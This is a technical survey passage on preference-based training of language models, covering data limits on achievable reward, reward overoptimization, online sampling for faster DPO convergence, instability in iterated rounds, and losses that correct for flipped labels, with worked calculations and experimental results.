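Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that nearly reaches the limit. They take √(2n) responses and compare every pair of them once, which uses no more than n comparisons. Labels without errors reveal the complete ranking. The reference policy in this construction picks at random among the ranked responses that suit the prompt. The trained policy draws about e^K of these, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the best. This costs at most K nats and, when K and the number of suitable responses are both large, gains about

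√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2n))))

Because the logarithm of √n is half the logarithm of n, the two data limits differ by a factor of at most about √2. For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the construction ranks 774 responses. The best has an average reward of 3.2, compared with an upper bound of 5.2.

If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can rank responses by their win rates instead. The reward it loses to ranking errors approaches zero as the dataset grows. When the label noise is comparable to the spread in rewards, the proof's bound on this loss is useless until n reaches about 10⁷⁰, but the actual loss should be much smaller. With 773 comparisons per response, a win rate of 90% has a standard error of only about one percentage point.

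In practice, K should grow like log(pn), because a smaller K wastes data and increasing it further doesn't help. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory predicts that expected true reward levels off beyond this point rather than falling. In the proof, the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so optimizing that score harder never lowers the expected true reward. It can fall only if the reward model is worse than this, for example if it gives an extreme score to a response that won its only comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm then depends on exp(error/β), so it grows quickly as β shrinks.

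More data raises the plateau slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 25%. Doubling the limit would require raising n to the fourth power, from 3,000 comparisons to about 80 trillion. The increase also depends on p, the fraction of compared responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, the full formula gives an increase of 45% for the same hundredfold growth in data. Nobody can measure p directly, so the law is more useful for predicting how the best K changes with n than for calculating the best K itself.

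### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For each of 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers grouped into 300 pairs. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, in a single pass. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward across all values of N.

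They also tried exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 responses by exp(learned reward/β). This imitates the ideal result of KL-regularized reinforcement learning without training a policy.

For each setting, they fitted four curves, each with a free intercept and slope, to the peak rewards of ten models. The table shows R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, for some of the settings.

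| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Bradley–Terry | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

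The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to n or √n. They hardly distinguish √(log n) from log n, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range of n and separate only in larger datasets. Log n fits slightly better in two of the rows. Increasing the data from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add a further 59% of the rise from 600 to 300,000 if growth follows √(log n), and 74% if it follows log n. Both imply steeply diminishing returns for a developer deciding whether to buy more labels.

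Under Bradley–Terry noise, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and the trend persisted with a somewhat looser fit. This may be because √(log n) changes slowly with n. In the two-cluster model, random flips at this rate would make each comparison worth about a ninth as much, but dividing 300,000 by nine lowers √(log n) by only 9%. Bradley–Terry errors should have an even smaller effect, since they fall mostly on closely matched pairs.

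For all four prompts the researchers examined, the true rewards had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side, unlike a normal distribution. The law fitted anyway, so its shape doesn't seem to depend on the exact distribution.

Some of the measured benefit of a larger dataset could come from more varied prompts or longer training. The dataset grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest version covered only two prompts. The number of training steps also grew, from one update for 600 comparisons to 500 updates for the full dataset. Training steps alone probably matter little, since extra passes over the same data brought no gain in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

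The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the K at which it occurs. Under the rule with p = 1, the best K for the full dataset would be about 13 nats, well beyond the 8 nats that best-of-8,192 can reach. The advice to raise K like log n therefore has less direct support than the curve for the achievable gain.

### From selected samples to trained policies and human labels

Best-of-N and tilting leave a policy's weights unchanged. Training the policy instead gains less learned reward for the same KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-N came close to the highest learned reward possible at every K. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of best-of-N's gain, even after an extensive search for good settings.

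Log n can't be used directly as a KL limit for training. For 93,000 comparisons, it is about 11 nats, but the smaller DPO model in Song and colleagues' summarization experiment reached 45 nats and still wrote usable summaries. Much of a trained policy's KL divergence probably comes from changes that have little to do with reward. The rise in learned reward may be a better measure for comparing optimization pressure across methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against learned reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike than they did against KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

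The experiment also used a single model, rather than people, to label the data and judge the results, so any bias the model had counted as quality. People disagree more when there is no correct answer. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that, as preference models grew and trained on more data, their test loss kept falling on questions with definite answers but quickly levelled off or even rose on subjective ones. A law fitted to a single consistent judge may therefore overestimate how much additional human comparisons help.

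Systematic errors in the labels would lower the whole curve. Suppose raters reward true quality plus an unrelated, normally distributed bonus whose standard deviation is half that of true quality. A policy that has learned their preferences perfectly gets only 89% of the true reward it could have gained at the same K, and 71% if the two standard deviations are equal. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change either figure.

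Finally, both the theorem and the experiment fix the pairs in advance. If labels contained no errors, a knockout tournament could find the best of n + 1 responses with n comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would find the best of only about √(2n). But a tournament has to choose each new pair based on earlier results, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

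## Fast convergence with fresh comparisons

A developer who can keep collecting comparisons can use earlier results to choose new pairs. Training can then be fast without overfitting, as long as the extra speed comes from the new labels.

### Where gradient descent ends up on fixed data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove a convergence rate for gradient descent on the DPO loss. They study policies built from d known features, with a cap on the size of the feature weights. Without the cap, the best-fitting margins could be infinite and there would be nothing to converge to. After t steps, the squared distance between the current weights and the best-fitting ones is at most of order

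(1/β) · (1 − β/n)^t

This is called linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The factor is close to 1 for a large dataset. With β at 0.1 and ten thousand comparisons, the bound takes about 69,000 steps to halve, though a real run may be much faster.

The best-fitting weights minimize the loss on the n recorded labels, including the wrong ones. The theorem therefore describes how fast a policy approaches the best fit to those labels, even if that fit is poor. A separate term, of order d/(βn), covers the error from having only n comparisons. With d = 100 features, β = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this term is 0.1 (omitting constants), however long training runs. Fitting a reward model first doesn't avoid the problem, because its sampling error, of order √(d/n), doesn't depend on the number of training steps either.

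### Choosing pairs so that the linear error cancels

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study optimization speed without sampling error. Their learner has a finite list of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and it uses the exact gradient, as if every pair had infinitely many labels. Let the error δ on a pair be the true reward gap minus the policy's margin.

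The gradient depends on the error in the win probability, σ(true gap) − σ(margin). For a small error δ in the margin, this is about δ times the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 for evenly matched responses and 0.20 at a gap of 1. Suppose the learner samples all pairs equally often and sets the learning rate so that one step fully corrects the evenly matched pairs. The same step removes only about 79% of the error on a pair with a gap of 1. Each step leaves some fraction of the error, so convergence is linear. Shi and colleagues prove that the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. They also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly.

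Their remedy is to sample each pair in proportion to 1 divided by the slope. At a reward gap of g this equals

2 + e^g + e^(−g)

which is easy to produce by mixing two ways of sampling. Drawing both responses uniformly gives the 2. Drawing one response in proportion to e^r and the other in proportion to e^(−r), where r is the reward, gives the other two terms. With the right learning rate, the correction to every pair now equals δ, up to terms of order δ². The linear part of the error cancels, and the error left after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. This is quadratic convergence.

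The true rewards are unknown, so a usable version replaces them with the rewards that the current policy implies. After T steps, its error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), compared with 0.5^(2^T − 1) for the version that uses the true rewards. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 for uniform sampling, 0.0000002 for the usable version and smaller still with the true rewards.

The algorithm is simple enough to run by hand for two responses with a true gap of 1 and a starting margin of 0. The table shows the remaining error δ.

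| Steps | Uniform sampling | Sampling by the current margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.0000004 |

With only one pair to learn, a higher learning rate would rescue uniform sampling. With many pairs, each gap needs a different rate.

Most of this advantage disappears when the learner has to estimate the gradient from a batch of labels. If the noise in the gradient has size s, and s is below 1/576, Shi and colleagues prove that the typical error falls to at most 14s after about log(1/s) steps. With s at 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller error with more steps. The noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, so halving the final error takes four times as many comparisons per step. Whether uniform sampling does worse than this under noise is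 an open question. The guarantee also requires noise that averages to zero, so it doesn't cover flipped labels, which shift every preference towards one half.

For language models, Shi and colleagues approximated their sampler by mixing the token scores of two models. Some pairs came from the current policy. In the rest, one response came from a distribution that exaggerated what training had changed, and the other from a distribution halfway back to the reference policy. They used the same reward model to produce soft labels for three rounds of training and to evaluate the results. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on test prompts.

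| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy brought most of the improvement. The mixed sampler added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, and the smaller gain is within the variation between random seeds. Since the same reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the results, the experiment couldn't have detected overfitting to that model's errors.

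### Training on the pairs with the largest errors

The preference pairs also affect speed. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a model's weights change faster under DPO when the preferred and rejected behaviours are easier to tell apart. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the training signal is stronger when good responses are common in the data.

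Picking the pairs that the policy gets most wrong also speeds up training. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that always picking the pair with the largest |δ| reaches any given accuracy in less than half as many steps as uniform sampling. But the proof assumes that the learner knows the true reward gaps. In practice a reward model has to estimate them, so a large |δ| may reflect the reward model's error rather than the policy's.

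In one example from Huang, Wu and colleagues, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The apparent error was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, so a rule that selects for large errors would prioritise this mislabelled pair. They avoid this by comparing the sizes of the two margins and ignoring their signs, which lowers the pair's score to 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3. However, the new rule also passes over pairs where the label is right and the model is confidently wrong.

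### How each batch improves the next

The analyses of speed above assume that the learner can freely sample any response, but a language model has to generate the responses first. If the reference policy rarely generates good ones, most comparisons provide little information about them. The coverage coefficient C measures this problem. Kim and colleagues show how repeated rounds of DPO can reduce C during training.

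They assume that the best regularized policy can be written as the reference policy reweighted by known features. Let ρ be the distance between the current policy's feature weights and the best policy's, and let C(ρ) be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance. Each round takes n comparisons from the current policy and fits DPO to them. The new distance is then at most about

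√(A · C(ρ) / n)

where A collects the constants. A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch tells the learner more about the responses that matter, and the distance shrinks again.

As a rough example, take the worst case, where C(ρ) grows like e^(2ρ), and suppose the batches are large enough for √(A/n) to equal 0.1. A policy at a distance of 3 has a C of about 400. Successive rounds reduce the distance to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12, and C falls to 56, 4.4 and 1.5 over the first three. The distance then settles at about 0.11. Each round fits only its own batch, so the size of the last batch limits the final accuracy.

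If each batch is two and a half times smaller, the first round gives a bound of 3.2, which is no improvement on 3, so the guarantee never takes effect. In general, the batch size must exceed a threshold proportional to the initial C. A developer who splits a labelling budget into many small rounds may therefore lose the benefit of using multiple rounds.

Batches needn't be the same size, though. If C falls quickly enough as the policy improves, training can reach the same accuracy with fewer labels by using a large first batch, then progressively smaller ones, and then a large final batch. The first must be large because coverage is poor, and the last for precision.

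### How many comparisons this saves

A learner that sees only comparisons from the reference policy can't improve its coverage. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for all such learners by constructing a reference policy that produces one response almost all the time, while the best policy spreads its probability nearly evenly. Most pairs then contain the common response twice and give no information about preferences. The error of any method on such data shrinks no faster than √(C/n), so n must scale as C divided by the square of the target error.

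With fresh batches, the part of the cost that depends on C grows only like C times the logarithm of one over the target error. For a target error of 0.01, and with constants omitted, the two are

- fixed data: C / 0.01² = 10,000 × C
- fresh batches: C × log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 × C

Fresh batches save less than the ratio of about 2,200 suggests, because they also have to average out the randomness in their own labels. This takes about R²/0.01² comparisons whatever C is, where R is the largest distance the theory allows. With C at 1,000 and R at 3, fixed data requires 10 million comparisons and fresh batches about 90,000, roughly a hundredfold saving. If the reference policy already covers the best policy well, with a C of about 1, fresh sampling saves nothing by this calculation.

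The omitted constants are also very large. With 100 features, the explicit factors in the proof multiply C by more than 20 million in the batch threshold. These factors apply when β is about 1/R, which keeps rewards in a moderate range. Without that assumption, the threshold grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because strong preferences are hard to measure. The theory explains why fresh batches help, but developers can't use it to choose a batch size.

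Kim and colleagues also describe a method that needs only two rounds. Half of the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen before training to measure every direction in feature space well. The first round produces a policy with good coverage, and the second uses this coverage to estimate the preferences accurately. The number of comparisons grows like dR² divided by the square of the target error and does not depend on C. The design is hard to carry out for large language models because it requires knowing the relevant features and solving an optimization problem over the possible responses for every prompt.

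### Experiments with fresh labels

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, comparing five rounds of fresh data with five passes over the first round's data. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and GPT-5-mini judged the summaries. Performance kept rising with fresh data, but on the fixed data it soon levelled off and began to decline after the first pass. The two runs took similar numbers of training steps, so the number of updates alone can't explain the decline. But the fresh run used five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't show that fresh labels beat an equal number collected at the start.

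The gap was smaller in chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds with fresh comparisons raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics were about the same for both methods.

Fresh comparisons also reduce overoptimization when developers train a separate reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. In the first round, the true reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization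 remained in every variant.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, whereas the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analysed keeps only the latest batch. Most of the advantage seems to come from the larger amount of data, because a mixture of old and new comparisons the size of one batch did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint every round was also safer. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimization, even though the new reward model was better.

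Fresh comparisons don't help every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that comparisons between a model's own responses were three times as effective as a static dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper attributes this difference to training stage, arguing that models need varied responses early in preference training and benefit from high-quality ones only later. A weak model that samples only from itself may never produce the responses it most needs to compare.

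### When repeated rounds become unstable

In the rounds described so far, the reference policy stays fixed and the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop both assumptions and study many rounds of IPO. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how far the reference policy moves towards the current policy each round, and λ is the share of samples drawn from the current policy.

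Suppose that three responses form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a. If the policy comes to favour A, the fresh comparisons mostly pit other responses against A. C wins those comparisons and gains probability, after which B starts to win against C, and so on. An even split between the three would be a natural compromise, but the policy moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

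α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

With win rates of 70%, a fixed reference policy and only fresh sampling, this happens when β is below 0.115, so a β of 0.1 is too small. If only half of the sampling comes from the current policy, the limit drops to 0.058. A second theorem guarantees that, for this cycle with only fresh sampling, the policy settles if β is above about 0.17.

When the responses have a consistent order, the danger is that the policy concentrates on very few of them. If developers replace the reference policy with the latest policy after every round, so that α is 1, the top response eventually gets all the probability. With α below 1, the policy has to satisfy

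log π = log π_ref + (average win probability) / (β(1 − α)) + constant

at any resting point. Moving the reference policy 90% of the way each round therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing β by ten. A developer who has chosen β carefully for a single round may be applying much more optimization pressure than intended.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. In theory, five rounds amount to one round with a β five times smaller. In their chat experiment, REBEL's length-corrected win rate rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the moving reference was still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

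Chen, He and colleagues tested their formulas on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 118 sets of four responses with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. Larger values of α and λ/β led to stronger oscillation in the sets with cycles and greater concentration in the others. These experiments simulated the update rule without a language model. Cycles were rare even though the construction mixed different criteria, so concentration looks like the more common risk.

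### Errors that fresh labels repeat

All of the fast rates assume that the annotator's labels differ from the true preferences only by random variation. Kim and colleagues note that when this assumption fails, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead. More rounds reduce random error, because each batch contains new draws and a chance mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the next, but they don't reduce systematic mistakes, which recur in every batch.

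Random label flips are a mild case. They shrink the reward gap that every round trains the policy towards, so the policy ranks responses correctly but favours the better ones less strongly than it should.

A shared bias can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example of a bonus for length, the short answer was better by 0.5, but the labels favoured the long one by 0.5. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best regularized policy for these labels gives the long answer 99.3% of the time, while the best one for true quality gives the short answer just as often. With faster convergence, the policy reaches the wrong answer in fewer rounds. If the bonus keeps growing with length, fresh sampling can do more harm than a fixed dataset, because each round shows the annotator longer answers than the last.

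Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that has generalized wrongly from its data. A reward model may overrate padded answers only because no rater had seen one. If so, raters who see them in the next round will mark them down. But if the raters like padding too, their new labels will reinforce the error.

Using a reward model as the annotator makes this limit explicit. Kim and colleagues analyse methods that learn directly from a reward model's scores. This removes the randomness of individual labels, so the sampling error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the bound on the total error never falls below the reward model's own error.

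## Losses that correct for a known rate of flipped labels

Random flips are easier to correct than a shared bias, because they pull every preference probability towards one half by a proportion that depends only on the flip rate ε. A developer who knows ε can build the correction into the loss.

### Three losses from one flip model

Let m be the margin in favour of the recorded winner and L(m) = −log σ(m) the DPO loss. Reversing the label turns the loss into L(−m). If every label has a probability ε of being the wrong way round, the model should predict the recorded label with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The exact likelihood loss is therefore

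−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a simpler loss called conservative DPO, or cDPO. It averages over the two directions of the label:

(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

This is the soft-label loss from earlier, with c set to 1 − ε for every pair. It is also an upper bound on the exact likelihood loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

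Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO, or rDPO, minimizes

[(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over the flips, this equals the loss that the clean label would have given. To see why, let m now be the margin in favour of the response that won before any flip. With probability 1 − ε the loss has the value above, and with probability ε the sign of m changes, so the average is

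[(1 − ε)² L(m) − ε(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε(1 − ε) L(−m) − ε² L(m)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m)

The L(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The proof does not depend on the logistic function, so the same construction works for reward models, IPO and SLiC.

The conservative loss lacks this property. If the true reward gap is 1, 20% of labels are flipped and data are unlimited, plain DPO learns a gap of 0.57. Conservative DPO learns a gap of only 0.34, because the flips shrink the preferences and the loss then shrinks them again. Robust DPO and the exact likelihood both recover the gap of 1.

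### What happens to a pair with one label

The logistic loss satisfies L(−m) = L(m) + m, which makes the two corrections easy to compare:

- conservative: L(m) + εm
- robust: L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss adds a reward for large margins, whereas the other loss adds a penalty for them. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the robust loss weights the recorded label by 1.33 and its reverse by −0.33, which simplifies to L(m) − m/3, where m is the margin. The table shows the loss on a single pair.

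| Margin | DPO | Exact likelihood | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.65 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 2.00 | −3.33 |

The conservative loss is smallest at a margin of log 4, about 1.39, where the model is 80% confident in the recorded winner. The other three losses have no finite optimum for a pair with one label. As the margin grows, the DPO and exact likelihood losses level off, while the robust loss falls without limit.

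The robust loss adds 1/3 to σ(−m), DPO's force on the margin, so the force never drops below 1/3. In the earlier one-pair calculation, DPO reached a margin of 10 only at t = 22,000, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Robust DPO would reach it at t = 26. If the label is flipped, the margin grows just as fast in the wrong direction.

The constant pull does no harm when many labels bear on the same question. With 20% of labels flipped, four fifths of the pulls point the right way and one fifth the wrong way, so together they add 0.2 to the average force. This exactly replaces the 0.2 that the flips removed, so the average force is the same as with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues point to this as an advantage, since robust DPO moves in the right direction faster than the other two losses. However, if a model has enough capacity to fit pairs separately, the right and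 wrong pulls no longer offset each other, and each margin follows its own label.

Collecting several labels per pair helps robust DPO less than it helps DPO. The robust loss has a finite optimum for a pair only if each response's share of the votes is above the flip rate ε. With a true reward gap of 1, a flip rate of 20% and five labels per pair, DPO lacks a finite optimum only when the vote is unanimous, which happens 11% of the time. Robust DPO also lacks one when the vote is four to one, so it has no finite optimum 47% of the time.

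Removing bias in expectation therefore has a price in variance. For a given margin, the standard deviation of the robust loss across flips is

|m| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

or about 0.67 times the margin at ε = 0.2. At a margin of 3 this is 2.0, for a loss that averages 0.05. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implied rewards already tend towards infinite size in practice, and the robust loss strengthens that tendency on a finite dataset. A developer who uses it has to cap the margins or stop early. With a cap, every pair that the model can fit on its own ends up at the cap, including the mislabelled ones, so the choice of cap matters a great deal.

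The clean loss can't be negative, so a clearly negative average training loss means that the model is fitting chance patterns in the labels or that the assumed ε is too high.

IPO avoids the problem because its squared loss outgrows any linear term. Applying the robust correction to IPO only moves its target from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)). This is the same as multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, so a developer who already tunes β gains nothing from the correction.

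### The guarantee and its assumptions

For policies built from d known features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's loss in true reward is, with high probability, at most of order

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Here κ is a feature-based coverage coefficient for the worst policy in the class, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin the class allows. The flip rate ε appears only in the factor 1 − 2ε, so robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as with clean labels. The same multiplier applies to ordinary DPO in Im and Li's two-cluster model, though the aim there was only to rank responses correctly.

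The theorem assumes that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that every label has the same known chance of being reversed, and that the reference policy generated both responses and covers every direction in feature space. It also assumes a limit on the size of the policy's weights, which rules out the runaway margins described above. The guarantee weakens quickly as this limit rises. Allowing margins of up to 10 instead of 5 makes γ, and hence the bound, about 150 times worse. For neural networks, the bound on the error in the weights also contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

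If the sampled comparisons leave some feature directions almost untested, the original proof gives a slower rate, n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improved this to n^(−1/2) for essentially the same loss, so four times as much data is enough. The proof still needs bounded weights and good coverage of every policy, as does much of the related theory. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which considers an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels, relies on a bounded training region for guarantees that hold throughout training.

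### How robust DPO did in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data. The table gives the average reward of the generated reviews.

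| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels even with two in five labels wrong, which is impressive, but the task suits it unusually well. The clean preferences were clear-cut, so very large margins did little harm, and a sentiment score doesn't drop when a policy writes the same positive phrase every time.

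The choice of β may also have helped. When reward gaps are small, robust DPO moves the policy about as far as plain DPO would with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and conservative DPO moves it about as far as plain DPO would with β divided by 1 − 2ε. All three methods used β = 0.1, so with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO corresponds to plain DPO with β at about 0.02, and conservative DPO to plain DPO with β at about 0.5. Tuning β separately for each method would have made the comparison fairer.

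The conservative loss looked better when used to train reward models. In the same task, reinforcement learning scored 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a conservative one and 0.94 with a robust one.

The other experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues with no added flips. The researchers tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best on held-out comparisons, and gave conservative DPO the same value. They measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate against the responses that raters had preferred. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. For GPT2-large, with a Llama-2 chat model as the judge, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The order is the same in both cases, but the gap between robust and plain DPO is modest, and only robust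 DPO had a setting tuned for it on this dataset.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Outside such experiments, nobody knows ε. Suppose a response wins a share q of its recorded comparisons and the developer assumes a flip rate of a. With unlimited data, robust DPO fits a preference probability of

(q − a) / (1 − 2a)

The table shows the reward gaps that result when the true flip rate is 20%.

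| Assumed rate | Conservative, true gap 1 | Robust, true gap 1 | Conservative, true gap 3 | Robust, true gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 1.71 | 0.44 | infinite |
| 40% | 0.11 | infinite | 0.22 | infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate makes the fitted gaps too small but keeps them in the right order, and the result is still better than making no correction. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous because the optimum can become infinite, however much data there is. This happens once the assumed rate exceeds the share of comparisons that the better response loses, which pushes the fitted probability above 100%. For a true gap of 3, an assumed rate of 23% is already too high. The conservative loss never fails this way, but at every positive setting in the table its gap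 is further from the true gap than the robust loss's, except where the robust gap is infinite.

Overestimating ε is also the easier mistake to make. Rates of disagreement between raters include close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. A developer who set ε using Liang and colleagues' estimate that 25% to 45% of labels are noise, for example, would count those close calls twice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests values between 0.05 and 0.2. That range seems sensible because overestimating ε is riskier than underestimating it, even though Gao, Alon and Metzler put the share of wrong labels at 20% to 40%.

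Held-out accuracy, which Chowdhury and colleagues used to tune ε, gives only a weak signal of the right value, because ε mostly changes the size of the margins and accuracy depends only on their sign. A developer can estimate ε better by adding pairs that every careful rater would judge the same way and counting the mistakes, since even a clearly better response can win at most a share 1 − ε of its recorded comparisons. This works only if raters mislabel hard pairs as often as easy ones.

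The flip rate probably varies across pairs, in which case a single rate overcorrects some pairs and undercorrects others. Suppose half the pairs have no flipped labels and 40% of the other half are flipped, for an average of 20%. For a true gap of 1, robust DPO with ε = 0.2 learns a gap of 2.04 on the clean half and 0.31 on the noisy half. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes both corrections for treating all pairs alike. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, add that a global rate can't identify which labels are wrong. Both papers instead estimate reliability for each pair.

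### Labels flipped on purpose

There is one setting in which the flip rate is known exactly. A preference can reveal something private, such as a person's attitude to financial risk. In randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, each person reverses their answer with a fixed probability before handing it over, so nobody can be sure what they really think. With a privacy budget b, the flip rate is

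ε = 1 / (e^b + 1)

A smaller privacy budget b gives more privacy but flips more labels. At b = 1, the flip rate is 27%, and the learner needs 4.7 times as many comparisons as with unaltered labels. At b = 0.5, the flip rate is 38%, and the learner needs about 17 times as many. The correction restores the labels people would have given, including their mistakes.

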